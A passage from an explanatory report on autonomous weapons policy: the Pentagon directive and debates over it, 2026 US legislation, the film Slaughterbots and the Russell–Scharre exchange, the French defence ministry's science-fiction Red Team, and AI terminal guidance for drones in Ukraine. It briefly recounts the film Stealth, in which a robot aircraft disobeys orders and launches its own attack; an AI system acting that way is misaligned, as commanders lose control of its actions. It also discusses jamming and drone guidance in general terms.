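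This supposed ban is the first of three myths that Horowitz tries to correct. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon but requires extra reviews for some, which he describes as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet, such as that troops can use it lawfully. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the revision, agrees that there is no ban but calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Both descriptions can be accurate because the items on the checklist are ordinary, but a programme manager has to persuade three of the most senior people in the Pentagon to sign, and later do it again. A manager with a choice of projects might well avoid that, and colleagues could come to regard the weapons as forbidden.

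The second myth is that a human must be in the loop when a weapon attacks. Horowitz calls this "perhaps the most pernicious" of the three, and senior defence leaders sometimes repeat it. As in his missile example, he says a person exercises the required judgment when deciding to use the weapon, and need not do so for each target. He also imagines a later generation of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed planes that fly alongside a human pilot, being authorised to find and attack enemy bombers. If testing had shown that they could identify bombers accurately, the commander would have exercised that judgment by sending them on the mission.

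His hardest example is an autonomous tank, which could meet so many kinds of targets and situations that it would probably need close supervision and a narrow mission. He writes that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how an autonomous weapon could work without weakening human accountability. The histories of Phalanx and Patriot support this.

The third myth is that the directive restricts research, prototypes and experiments. According to Horowitz, nothing in it regulates them. That is true of senior review, which comes after early experiments, but the claim is slightly too broad because the directive applies to "design" and "testing" as well as to purchases. Its definition of fielding also includes prototypes if troops use them in operations. A company could test the tank-hunting drone on a range for years without senior approval, but the Army could not send the same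 prototype to war without approval or a waiver.

Horowitz believes these myths have slowed the adoption of autonomous weapons because officials feared bureaucratic barriers that did not exist. He is well placed to know, but he names no programme that was delayed, so it is hard to judge how much delay there was. If he is right, officials slowed adoption by misreading their own department's policy, without any influence from fiction, and their mistake had the opposite effect from the one that critics attribute to killer robot films.

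Horowitz objects to "loop" language because it suggests constant supervision and because it can refer to two different decisions. In the tactical loop, someone decides whether a particular weapon should hit a particular target. In the operational loop, someone approves a mission and sends forces to carry it out. A human is always in the operational loop, so an official can truthfully promise "a human in the loop" even when the audience takes this to mean that a human will decide on every shot. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks the phrase is awkward there but defensible because the stakes are so high.

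He wants officials to speak of human responsibility instead. That would remove the ambiguity, but also some useful information. A human is responsible for both Phalanx and the air-to-air missile he describes, but a sailor can stop the gun, while nobody can recall the missile. The directive marks this difference with the term "operator-supervised", and its defensive exemptions depend on the distinction. The Pentagon would lose little by dropping the word "loop" if its officials used "operator-supervised" in public.

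### Objections from Human Rights Watch and Harvard

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 directive. They accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but judged this one an inadequate response to the dangers. The clinic wrote in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that, "instead of creating adequate controls", the directive could make these weapons easier to develop.

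They and Horowitz hardly disagree about the facts on this point. He praises the directive because it "enables" autonomous weapons while making sure they work. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense also thought the new text made approval easier, because the old text was more ambiguous about the requirements a weapon had to meet. The dispute is about whether the United States should have the weapons at all, and better drafting of the directive would not settle it.

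Campaigners also complain that the standard is vague. The directive never states what level of human judgment is appropriate, so the officials who decide whether a weapon meets the standard also decide, in effect, what it means. This flexibility is deliberate, and other requirements are more precise, especially the requirement that a weapon stop if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. But the word "appropriate" would do little to stop an official who wanted to approve a doubtful weapon.

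They also object to the waiver and to the secrecy. One official can set aside both reviews, and the directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The law on notifying Congress, passed after their review, partly addresses this by requiring the deputy secretary to give Congress reasons for a waiver, but Congress still cannot block one. Their objection to the secrecy is strong. The Pentagon may have good grounds to hide how a weapon chooses targets, but it could publish the number of weapons it has reviewed, approved and rejected without revealing that. It released a similar figure, zero, in 2019.

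### The 2026 memorandum

The directive is also only a policy, so a later administration can rewrite it. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to respect the chain of command and to be consistent with a broader policy of adopting AI faster and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it does not specify what should change. An official could read this as an invitation to shorten senior review or to exempt more weapons. But the same policy requires the AI that the military adopts to be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a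 system and "take corrective action as needed". Horowitz's missile, which nobody can recall after launch, would have trouble meeting that definition if it applied to each weapon in flight, but would meet it if corrective action could mean withdrawing a faulty model from service.

Several people outside the administration want the directive's definitions changed. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security considers a wholesale overhaul unnecessary but asks where the directive would place AI agents that plan an operation and offer commanders courses of action. The current text is built around a single weapon and its operator, so it gives little guidance on either the connecting software or the planning agents.

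Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried about speed. In a letter to the Pentagon, he questioned whether 90 days left enough time to study the risk that autonomous weapons might attack American troops (Gallego, 2026). The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a precedent for such friendly fire. Gallego also warned that an enemy could trick hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident, after which an allied country might restrict American use of its bases or airspace. He asked for answers by 26 June.

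The deadline passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, though it may have finished one without announcing it. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 version still applies, and they have no new text to show whether the administration has loosened the rules.

### The defence bills in Congress

While the Pentagon worked on its update, senators tried to put much of the existing directive into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. Congress almost always passes this annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in the second week of June 2026.

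According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would make senior review a legal requirement. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but make it more specific by adding conditions. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

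Some of these conditions go further than the directive. If every weapon must allow its operator to intervene, the Pentagon could not field a missile that chooses its own target beyond radio contact. A more lenient lawyer might count a timer or a boundary programmed before launch as a method of termination. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it evidently did not mean to stop autonomous weapons in general. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

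The bill would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. Strict standards would not help much if the office had too few people to test weapons against them.

One provision would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. *Colossus* depicts the kind of arrangement this would forbid, as does the half of *WarGames* that Reagan's question did not cover. Members of both parties had proposed a similar ban in 2023. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

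Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator and a former Navy combat pilot, contributed the requirement that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Arms Control Association traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to one by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, though Arizona news reports presented the whole measure as Kelly's amendment. All four legislators are Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

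O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Kelly's measure would effectively override Trump's memorandum by preventing humans from being removed from the process of choosing and attacking targets. The measure would certainly limit what the Pentagon could take out of the directive, since a policy cannot repeal a law. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon could have ultimate responsibility for its attacks without approving each one. Kelly voted against the complete bill, which the committee passed by 18 votes to 9, objecting to its cost of $1.15 trillion and to the president's conduct of the war with Iran.

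The House Armed Services Committee approved the House's own version on 4 June, the day before the memorandum, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). An earlier subcommittee text includes a section on updating the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* shows that the bill went on to the floor debate and amendment stage.

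Neither version seems to have become law by late 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of the spending bill for the same fiscal year, refers to the Senate's version by its bill number, S. 4784. The two chambers must agree on one text and the president must sign it, so the Senate's conditions could still change or disappear. Until a bill passes, the Pentagon can change senior review on its own, as long as it tells the defence committees within 30 days.

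## Slaughterbots and the French Red Team

Studios made most of the films in this debate to sell tickets, but the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* had a political purpose, as did the stories that the French defence ministry began commissioning from science-fiction writers in 2019. If fiction can influence policy, the effect should be easier to find in these two cases than with *The Terminator*, because their sponsors said whom they wanted to influence.

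### A weapon that works too well

*Slaughterbots* lasts a little under eight minutes and opens like a technology company's product launch. The head of a fictional arms maker shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges, and carries a small explosive charge, which he demonstrates on a mannequin. He says that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unidentified attackers then get hold of the drones. One swarm breaks into the US Capitol and kills politicians from only one party, and other swarms kill student activists in several countries. At the end Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appears as himself and asks viewers to support a ban.

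Each drone looks for people who match a description, as the Terminator does with its telephone directory. But the drones have no goals of their own, and the danger in the film is that they do what their users tell them, not that they disobey or make mistakes. *Slaughterbots* is close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon on two of the five points of comparison, what the machine decides and what form it takes. It is much bleaker on two others, because nobody in the film can stop the weapon or is held responsible for it.

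Russell told Crowder (2017), who interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, why he made the film. A very senior Pentagon official had assured him that, according to the department's experts, there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had never worried about that, and he thought that if this official had misunderstood the campaign so badly, probably everyone else had too. Journalists added to the misunderstanding with their pictures. Fortson, who profiled Russell for a newspaper, reports that Russell refuses interviews until the journalist promises not to use a picture of a Terminator.

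A humanoid robot would have confirmed the misunderstanding. Small drones also suited Russell's argument about numbers. Each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so the number of pilots limits the number of attacks, and software removes that limit. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees, and that once machines can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want." In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines drones smaller than a tin of shoe polish, packed a million to a shipping container. That is roughly possible, since a forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per drone, the volume of a cube about 4 centimetres wide.

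Early campaigners had warned that a robot might shoot a child holding a toy gun. Russell came to see this emphasis on accidents as a strategic mistake. Governments can answer it by promising more accurate weapons, but greater accuracy would make the drones in his film more dangerous. He preferred to appeal to national self-interest. His precedent was from 1969, when President Nixon gave up biological weapons after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. Scientists had warned the White House three years earlier that such weapons would become cheap and widespread.

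Little of Russell's one-page outline ended up in the film. Space Digital, a British film and effects company, came up with the product launch. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for the production. All the drones are computer-generated, even the one in the executive's hand, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI still thought the launch was real.

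### The audience in Geneva and online

The film premiered alongside the CCW talks in Geneva in November 2017. Digital Trends quotes Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador, telling the meeting that "the robots are not taking over the world". When Russell gave a presentation, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell had made the film partly to stop people from saying this.

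Figures for the wider audience vary widely. Crowder wrote of hundreds of thousands of YouTube views in early December 2017, and Scharre reported more than 2 million later that month. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) gives over 70 million. That figure comes from the film's sponsor and presumably includes copies on other sites, but even the lowest count is high for a film about arms control.

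Russell also noticed that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace images of Terminators in news articles. He gives no count, and some editors still chose the Terminator in 2022 and 2025. But this shift, which he wanted, may be the film's clearest effect.

The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference. In it, the drones have become a convenient weapon for any group that wants to attack a particular person or population. It also promotes a more specific remedy, the ICRC's existing proposal for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and Russell wrote the following spring that public outreach and the other methods he had tried had "yielded little progress so far."

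### Scharre against Russell

Scharre attacked the first film in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in December 2017. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), he conceded that the film "works great" as propaganda but thought it failed completely as an argument for a ban. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, and Scharre answered them in February.

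Scharre, as quoted by CNAS (2018), accepted that both sides considered the same things technologically feasible, and thought they differed over how people and institutions would respond. That agreement included recognising individuals. Russell had told Crowder that within a few months he could build a drone that would fly into a building, recognise a particular person's face and hand over a rose. He thought a wartime crash programme might produce a miniature, mass-produced weapon in less than two years. He considered this easier than building a computer for a self-driving car, because a weapon that works half the time is good enough.

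An attacker may accept missing the target half the time, but the software can also identify the wrong person. Suppose a swarm searches a city of 100,000 people for one activist, and its software wrongly matches one stranger in a thousand. It would pick out about 100 strangers along with the activist. An army that obeyed the law of war could not use such a weapon, though a terrorist might. The selective killing in the film is therefore much harder than a massacre. Small drones in recent wars have mostly attacked vehicles, positions and soldiers that a pilot could see, and there is no public record of a swarm hunting named people by their faces.

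The first assumption that Scharre disputed, in the list that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces, was that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Governments have mass-produced drones. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* cites Vladimir Putin's statement that Russia had made 1.5 million in a year. But armies want them mainly for use against enemy forces, and people still fly most of them. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote control and did not really cooperate with one another. He expected cooperative swarms to arrive over several decades.

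Russell had reasoned that anyone who wanted to use tens of thousands of drones would have to make them autonomous, because there wouldn't be enough pilots. The war in Ukraine is evidence against this, at least for attacks spread over weeks, but it doesn't settle whether he is right about tens of thousands of drones attacking at once, which is the case that worries him.

The executive in the film boasts that nothing can stop his drones. Russell told Crowder that the executive would naturally say that, but that he too knew of no effective countermeasure. He said a Navy laser could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and defensive drones would have to be waiting almost everywhere. Scharre replied that the American government was working on many ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. He recommended more layers of defence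 against the film's larger drones, which blast holes in walls to let the small ones in.

Armed forces did adapt quickly. The Islamic State first attacked with an armed drone in October 2016, and The American Conservative reports that within weeks soldiers were getting jamming guns and shotgun shells that contain a wire net. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 test in the Utah desert of a drone that hunts other drones. In Ukraine both armies have hung nets over roads, a much larger version of Scharre's chicken wire. These defenses have stopped a great many drones, but they haven't made soldiers safe from them.

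But most of the people in the film are civilians. Weaver (2017), in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, points out that police cannot fire lasers or bullets across a city, and that a million-dollar defence is far too expensive for most civilian places. A drone with no operator also has no control link to jam. Weaver, who develops drones, wanted the US government to fund research into cheap defences that would at worst bruise a bystander. Scharre is more persuasive than Russell about military bases but less persuasive about universities.

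Scharre disputed two further assumptions: that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks. But he thought terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons and that no ban would prevent it. Russell replies that a treaty would limit quantity. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept anyone from mass-producing them, partly because companies must check who is ordering suspicious amounts of an ingredient. A group with only a few dozen drones could pilot them remotely, so it would gain little from making them autonomous.

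In his last reply in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to two recent attacks, one by thirteen homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one by three remote-controlled boats on a tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted that groups like those responsible would launch larger attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but not on a scale that would justify the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". So far he has been right about the scale. But governments now own far more small drones than they did in 2018, so terrorist groups have more to steal or buy.

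The film's scenario requires all four disputed assumptions to be true. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 41 per cent. The true figure would probably be higher than this multiplication gives, because the assumptions aren't independent; mass production, for example, makes theft more likely. A viewer who sees the events follow one another may not notice how many have to happen. But even a 6 per cent chance of massacres on this scale would be a good reason to try to prevent them, so Scharre can be right about the film's plausibility and still be wrong about the ban.

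He also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, since they hit their intended targets fairly accurately. The sequel addresses this objection with the ICRC's proposal, which would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

### How the French Red Team worked

In summer 2019, the French defence ministry's innovation agency, the general staff and two other directorates decided to form a red team of science-fiction writers, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. In military usage, a red team plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The ministry wanted this one to write stories that would unsettle its own staff.

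The main reason was the long life of military equipment. *La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022), an account by people who ran the project, gives the example of a nuclear missile submarine. It takes more than twenty years to develop and patrols for about thirty, so one planned from 2022 would have to cope with the wars of the 2070s. Ordinary forecasting has a poor record over such periods. The book cites a history of the US Army's forecasts since 1945, most of which turned out wrong, and notes that planners tend to stay close to their own experience.

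The team consisted of about ten novelists, screenwriters and illustrators, none with military experience. Université PSL in Paris ran the project, brought in scientists to brief the writers and helped familiarise them with the armed forces. The writers then took an assumption the forces regarded as unthinkable and worked out what its consequences might be between 2030 and 2060. They did not have to say how likely the scenario was, but it had to be plausible enough that officers would discuss the threat instead of the story's flaws. They added videos, illustrations and 3D models to the texts.

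Emmanuel Chiva, the innovation agency's director when the project began, told SD Québec (2023) that a Blue Team of officers, engineers and specialists in international relations then looked for ways to respond. Much of this work is secret. In April 2021, Chiva said the year's topics were entirely classified because the ministry did not want to "give ideas to our opponents" (Defense News, *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment*, 2021). But PSL's *Red Team Defense* announced scenarios from that season that the public could read online.

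"P-Nation", one of the first scenarios, appeared in December 2020. In the 2030s, ecological disasters and spreading deserts drive millions of people from their homes, while the sea erodes the coasts of the countries they flee to. Some governments implant chips in their citizens to control them. People who refuse the chip join the refugees, and states push both groups out to sea, where they build floating shanty towns. The towns become the P-Nation, the first nation without a territory. To survive, it raids the land for supplies, attacks industrial sites and practises piracy online. French officers have to work out how to fight an enemy that has no land to occupy.

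No machine rebels in the scenario. In another scenario listed by PSL, genetic interventions turn nature into deadly green zones that spread across the battlefield, which is a little closer to Čapek's idea of a creation that escapes its makers.

### What the ministry did with the stories

The ministry has published more about its intentions than about results. Its June 2022 press release, *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (Ministère des Armées, 2022), says the aim is to "feed" the ministry's thinking about strategy, operations, technology and organisation. A year later, *Menaces du futur* (Ministère des Armées, 2023) announced the end of the third season and two new scenarios, which the team presented at an evening event at the Banque de France. The ministry does not seem to have publicly connected any scenario to a purchase, a doctrine or a rule.

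Roussié and colleagues come closest to doing so. They call "P-Nation" timely and mention two official initiatives on climate and energy. One is a defence energy strategy meant to make the forces less dependent on oil, but by their dates the minister presented it around September 2020, about three months before "P-Nation". The other is a research institute's report on climate change and armed forces. It came out in January 2021, a month after the scenario, but the ministry had presumably ordered it before the scenario appeared. Both initiatives show that officials were already interested in the subject, and neither can be a result of the story.

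The Blue Team may have produced decisions that remain secret. The project is also hard to judge by events. *The French army's Red Team program* describes the stories as meant to provoke the armed forces into acting early, so that the imagined dangers never happen. If no P-Nation ever appears, the French forces may have prevented it, or it may never have been likely. Only a record of what officials changed, and why, could show which explanation is right.

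The project has nevertheless kept its good reputation. Theatrum Belli's *Et si l’armée était le seul endroit où l’on est encore capable* (2026) cites it as an example of how the French armed forces think ahead.

Sangar (2025), in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting*, is more critical. He asks why a project for military planners needed videos, press coverage and a book that became a bestseller. His main example is "Chronicle of a Foretold Cultural Death", in which people withdraw into digital "safe spheres", each with its own version of reality. The civilian authorities can do nothing, and the army steps in to dismantle the spheres and reunite the country. Sangar thinks the public learns from such plots to see the armed forces as the only institution that works, at a time when retired French generals have openly warned of the nation's collapse.

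Sales and favourable reviews show that people paid attention, but Sangar does not measure whether anyone came to want a more powerful army. His question about publicity is still a good one, because the ministry could have challenged its planners in private, and a published story in which soldiers rescue the nation from helpless civilians flatters the organisation that paid for it.

### Useful fiction and borrowed aircraft carriers

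Sangar notes that the American and British armed forces have similar projects. The best-known practitioners are the American political scientist P. W. Singer and the American writer August Cole, who call their method "useful fiction". Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war in which China and Russia attack the United States and hidden flaws in imported chips disable American weapons. It has hundreds of endnotes because Singer and Cole include only technology that already exists or is in development. They have since written stories for military clients, including a collection for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Singer and Cole stay much closer to existing research than the French team does, so their stories are easier to check and probably less surprising.

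The Pentagon later ran a programme of uncrewed ships called Ghost Fleet Overlord. The shared name is weak evidence that Singer and Cole's novel led anyone to buy a ship, because sailors used "ghost fleet" for mothballed ships long before 2015 and the Navy had been working on uncrewed vessels for years.

Armed forces also influence stories that they do not commission. The Pentagon lends film-makers ships, aircraft, bases and personnel if it approves of the script, and it can ask for changes first. Producers normally pay the extra costs, but they get to use equipment that no studio could build, such as an aircraft carrier. *Top Gun* (1986) is a famous example.

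The Pentagon has also given this help to films about killer machines. *Stealth* (2005) was filmed partly aboard the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. In it, the Navy's experimental robot aircraft disobeys orders after a lightning strike and sets off on its own attack, though it later redeems itself. The US Air Force assisted *Terminator Salvation* (2009), in which the human resistance fights Skynet with conventional aircraft. Officials evidently thought a malevolent machine on screen would not harm them as long as the people in uniform looked brave and competent. The documented influence here goes mostly from the military to the film, because officials can withhold equipment such as an aircraft carrier until they approve the script.

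### Looking for a decision

No public record links either project to a later policy the way records link *WarGames* to Reagan's directive. *Slaughterbots* was shown on a known date and drew an angry reply from an ambassador, but nobody has identified a government document that resulted from the showing or the reply.

One policy proposal closely matches the film. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house to look for a compromise. They considered banning only autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small weapons for killing people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Their precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing, but worried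 that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill.

Tegmark co-founded the institute that paid for the film, so the proposal did not come from an official persuaded by the film. Russell had also described tiny, cheap, lethal drones to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, two years before *Slaughterbots*, so the film spread an argument he had already made. It may have made the argument easier to remember, but none of the experiments on public opinion tested that.

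The best reason to use fiction like this is that officials can misunderstand what a critic is describing, as the man who reassured Russell about Skynet did. An eight-minute film can correct that misunderstanding faster than a paper on target selection. *Slaughterbots* also prompted Scharre to list the assumptions he rejected, which gave both sides specific claims to argue about. For the French ministry, ten writers also cost very little compared with a submarine, and as outsiders they can suggest an embarrassing defeat without damaging a military career.

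But a vivid story can make an unlikely chain of events feel probable, and the story's sponsor chooses those events. Roussié and colleagues worry that planners are too attached to what they have already experienced. Officers could become just as attached to a memorable scenario, and prepare for floating pirates while neglecting a more ordinary threat. Advocates, by contrast, risk giving their opponents a work of fiction to criticise, as Russell's film did. Scharre called it "very much science fiction" while agreeing that engineers could build the drone.

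The ministry can find out whether its stories were useful more easily than Russell can, because it employs the people who were supposed to act on them. It could ask the Blue Team which plans they changed after reading a scenario and publish the number, even if the plans must stay secret.

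## Drones that find their own targets in Libya and Ukraine

Most small armed drones in the war in Ukraine have a pilot, who sits some way behind the front and steers by live video. Since 2021 the press has reported three cases in which drones may have killed without a pilot: in Libya in 2020, near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in 2024, and in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The evidence is much better for some of these reports than for others. Armies had reasons to want such drones, mainly radio jamming, long before they could build them cheaply.

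### Pilots, marked targets and searches

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck on a road 25 kilometres away. The pilot of an ordinary drone flies it there, finds the truck on his screen and steers until the drone hits it. With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the truck but then marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone toward it by comparing each new video frame with the marked patch. With a searching drone, programmers train the software on pictures of trucks, the crew sets an area, and the drone attacks an object there that looks enough like a truck, without anyone having to see it first. The Pentagon calls a drone that follows a marked target semi-autonomous and one that searches for any truck autonomous.

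Jamming is most effective against a piloted drone at the end of its flight, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and far from its pilot. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A jammer 200 metres from the drone is 100 times closer than a pilot's transmitter 20 kilometres away, so it can match the transmitter's signal with one ten-thousandth of the power.

The curve of the earth can block the pilot's signal at the same moment. By the rule of thumb for a warship's radar, a pilot whose antenna is 4 metres above the ground loses contact with a drone 25 kilometres away once it drops below about 17 metres, even over flat ground. Hills raise that height, and a drone has to drop below it to hit a truck. Some crews relay the signal through a second drone.

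Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. RBC-Ukraine reports that TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, does this for the final 400 to 500 metres, while Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 to 1,000 metres. At 80 kilometres an hour, the top speed of the company's own drone, those distances take between 18 and 45 seconds, during which jamming the pilot's link makes no difference.

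But terminal guidance does not help if the pilot never gets a picture in which to mark a target, which can happen when jamming covers too wide an area or the target is too far behind the front. A drone can fly to fixed coordinates by itself, but a truck may have left before the drone arrives. Commanders who want to hit moving targets deep in jammed territory therefore have a strong reason to use software that can search for them. With such software, the number of pilots also no longer limits how many drones can attack, as Russell argued in *Slaughterbots*.

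Both armies also have drones that trail a thin optical fibre, so jamming does not make searching drones inevitable. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, which leaves no radio link to jam. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, that these drones made the contest between jammers and radio-controlled drones obsolete in 2024. That seems exaggerated, since Ukraine was still receiving tens of thousands of radio-controlled drones with terminal guidance in 2026. The fibre also adds weight and can snag, and the drone still needs a pilot.

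Fibre was also attractive because the early software worked less well than hoped. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both sides had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic ones instead. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle that a person had correctly chosen as the target, but the software loses it at the last moment and the drone swerves into a pile of debris.

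A searching drone can make that mistake and can also pick the wrong target to begin with, because it has to find the target as well as follow it. In a hypothetical area with 5 military trucks and 500 other objects that the drone might examine, software that recognises 90 per cent of the trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of the other objects for trucks would on average find 4.5 real trucks and 10 false ones. About two in three of the objects it identified as trucks would be something else. That share would be much lower on an empty stretch of front line and higher in a town, which fits Horowitz's view that autonomous weapons work best on a "cleaner" battlefield.

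### What Ukraine buys

A Ukrainian weapon can move quickly from a workshop to a state catalogue, as The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module did. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, co-founder of the pet-camera company Petcube, started the firm in Kyiv in 2023, according to RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. (A pilot steers an FPV, or "first-person view", drone through the drone's own camera.) One frontline unit ordered the first batch of modules after a demonstration. The defence ministry later certified the module, and UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that roughly 20 brigades use it.

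Other manufacturers then built the TFL-1 module into their drones. In September 2025 the maker of the Vyriy-10 announced a version with the module (Ukrainska Pravda, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, 2025). By July 2026 the Kolibri, made by one of Ukraine's biggest FPV producers, also had it (DroneXL, 2026).

| Product | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 module alone | about $70 to $100 | DroneXL, UAS Vision |
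| Vyriy-10 drone with TFL-1 | 18,500 hryvnias (about $450) | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Lupynis-10 drone with TFL-1 | 20,500 hryvnias ($480) | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Lupynis-10 with TFL-1 and a thermal camera | 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,100) | RazomUA |

Ukrainian units choose much of this equipment themselves. They earn points, called e-points or e-scores, for confirmed strikes on Russian soldiers and equipment, and spend them at Brave1, a state-run online marketplace for weapons. According to The Fourth Law, a confirmed strike with a TFL-1 drone earns extra points. One point buys about 10,000 hryvnias' worth of equipment, more than half the price of a Vyriy-10 with the module. The state thus rewards units for using drones with guidance, and a popular product can spread from brigade to brigade without an order from headquarters.

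The accuracy figures used to market the module are impressive but rest on little evidence. RBC-Ukraine and UAS Vision both report that all of the first ten test launches hit their targets. A module with a true hit rate of 80 per cent would score ten out of ten about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so the result is consistent with the 80 per cent hit rate that Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives for combat. RazomUA says guidance adds 10 per cent to the cost and increases effectiveness two to four times.

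If these figures are right, an ordinary drone hits its target 20 to 40 per cent of the time and costs about $436. Each hit then costs about $600 with guidance and between $1,100 and $2,200 without it. The figures probably overstate the module's benefit, because they seem to come largely from its maker and the early users it recruited. But guidance this cheap would be worth buying even if it only raised the hit rate from 40 to 50 per cent.

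Foreign governments buy such drones for Ukraine on a larger scale. Janes (2026) reports that the Ukrainian company Skyfall and the Swiss-American company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones, paid for by Germany, in July 2026. Each carries Skynode S, a computer that can guide the drone to its target after the drone loses both radio contact and satellite navigation.

None of these purchases requires a drone to choose its own target. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) found in March that military AI in Ukraine was still mainly "human-in-the-loop", and Kostiuk and colleagues also found that people kept control of decisions to kill. On DroneXL's autonomy scale, a human picks every target for a "Level 1" drone. DroneXL adds that Ukraine deliberately has people choose the targets for its long-range drones because these spend hours over civilian areas.

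Ukraine also has a formal limit, which in one respect goes further than the Pentagon's directive. It bans drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The ban can't cover all use of AI in the final stage, as another account claims, because the defence ministry certified a module that uses AI in that stage. The limit may not last, since Ukrainian officials said in June 2026 that the government was discussing looser rules with arms companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets independently in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014.

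### How Russia gets its drones

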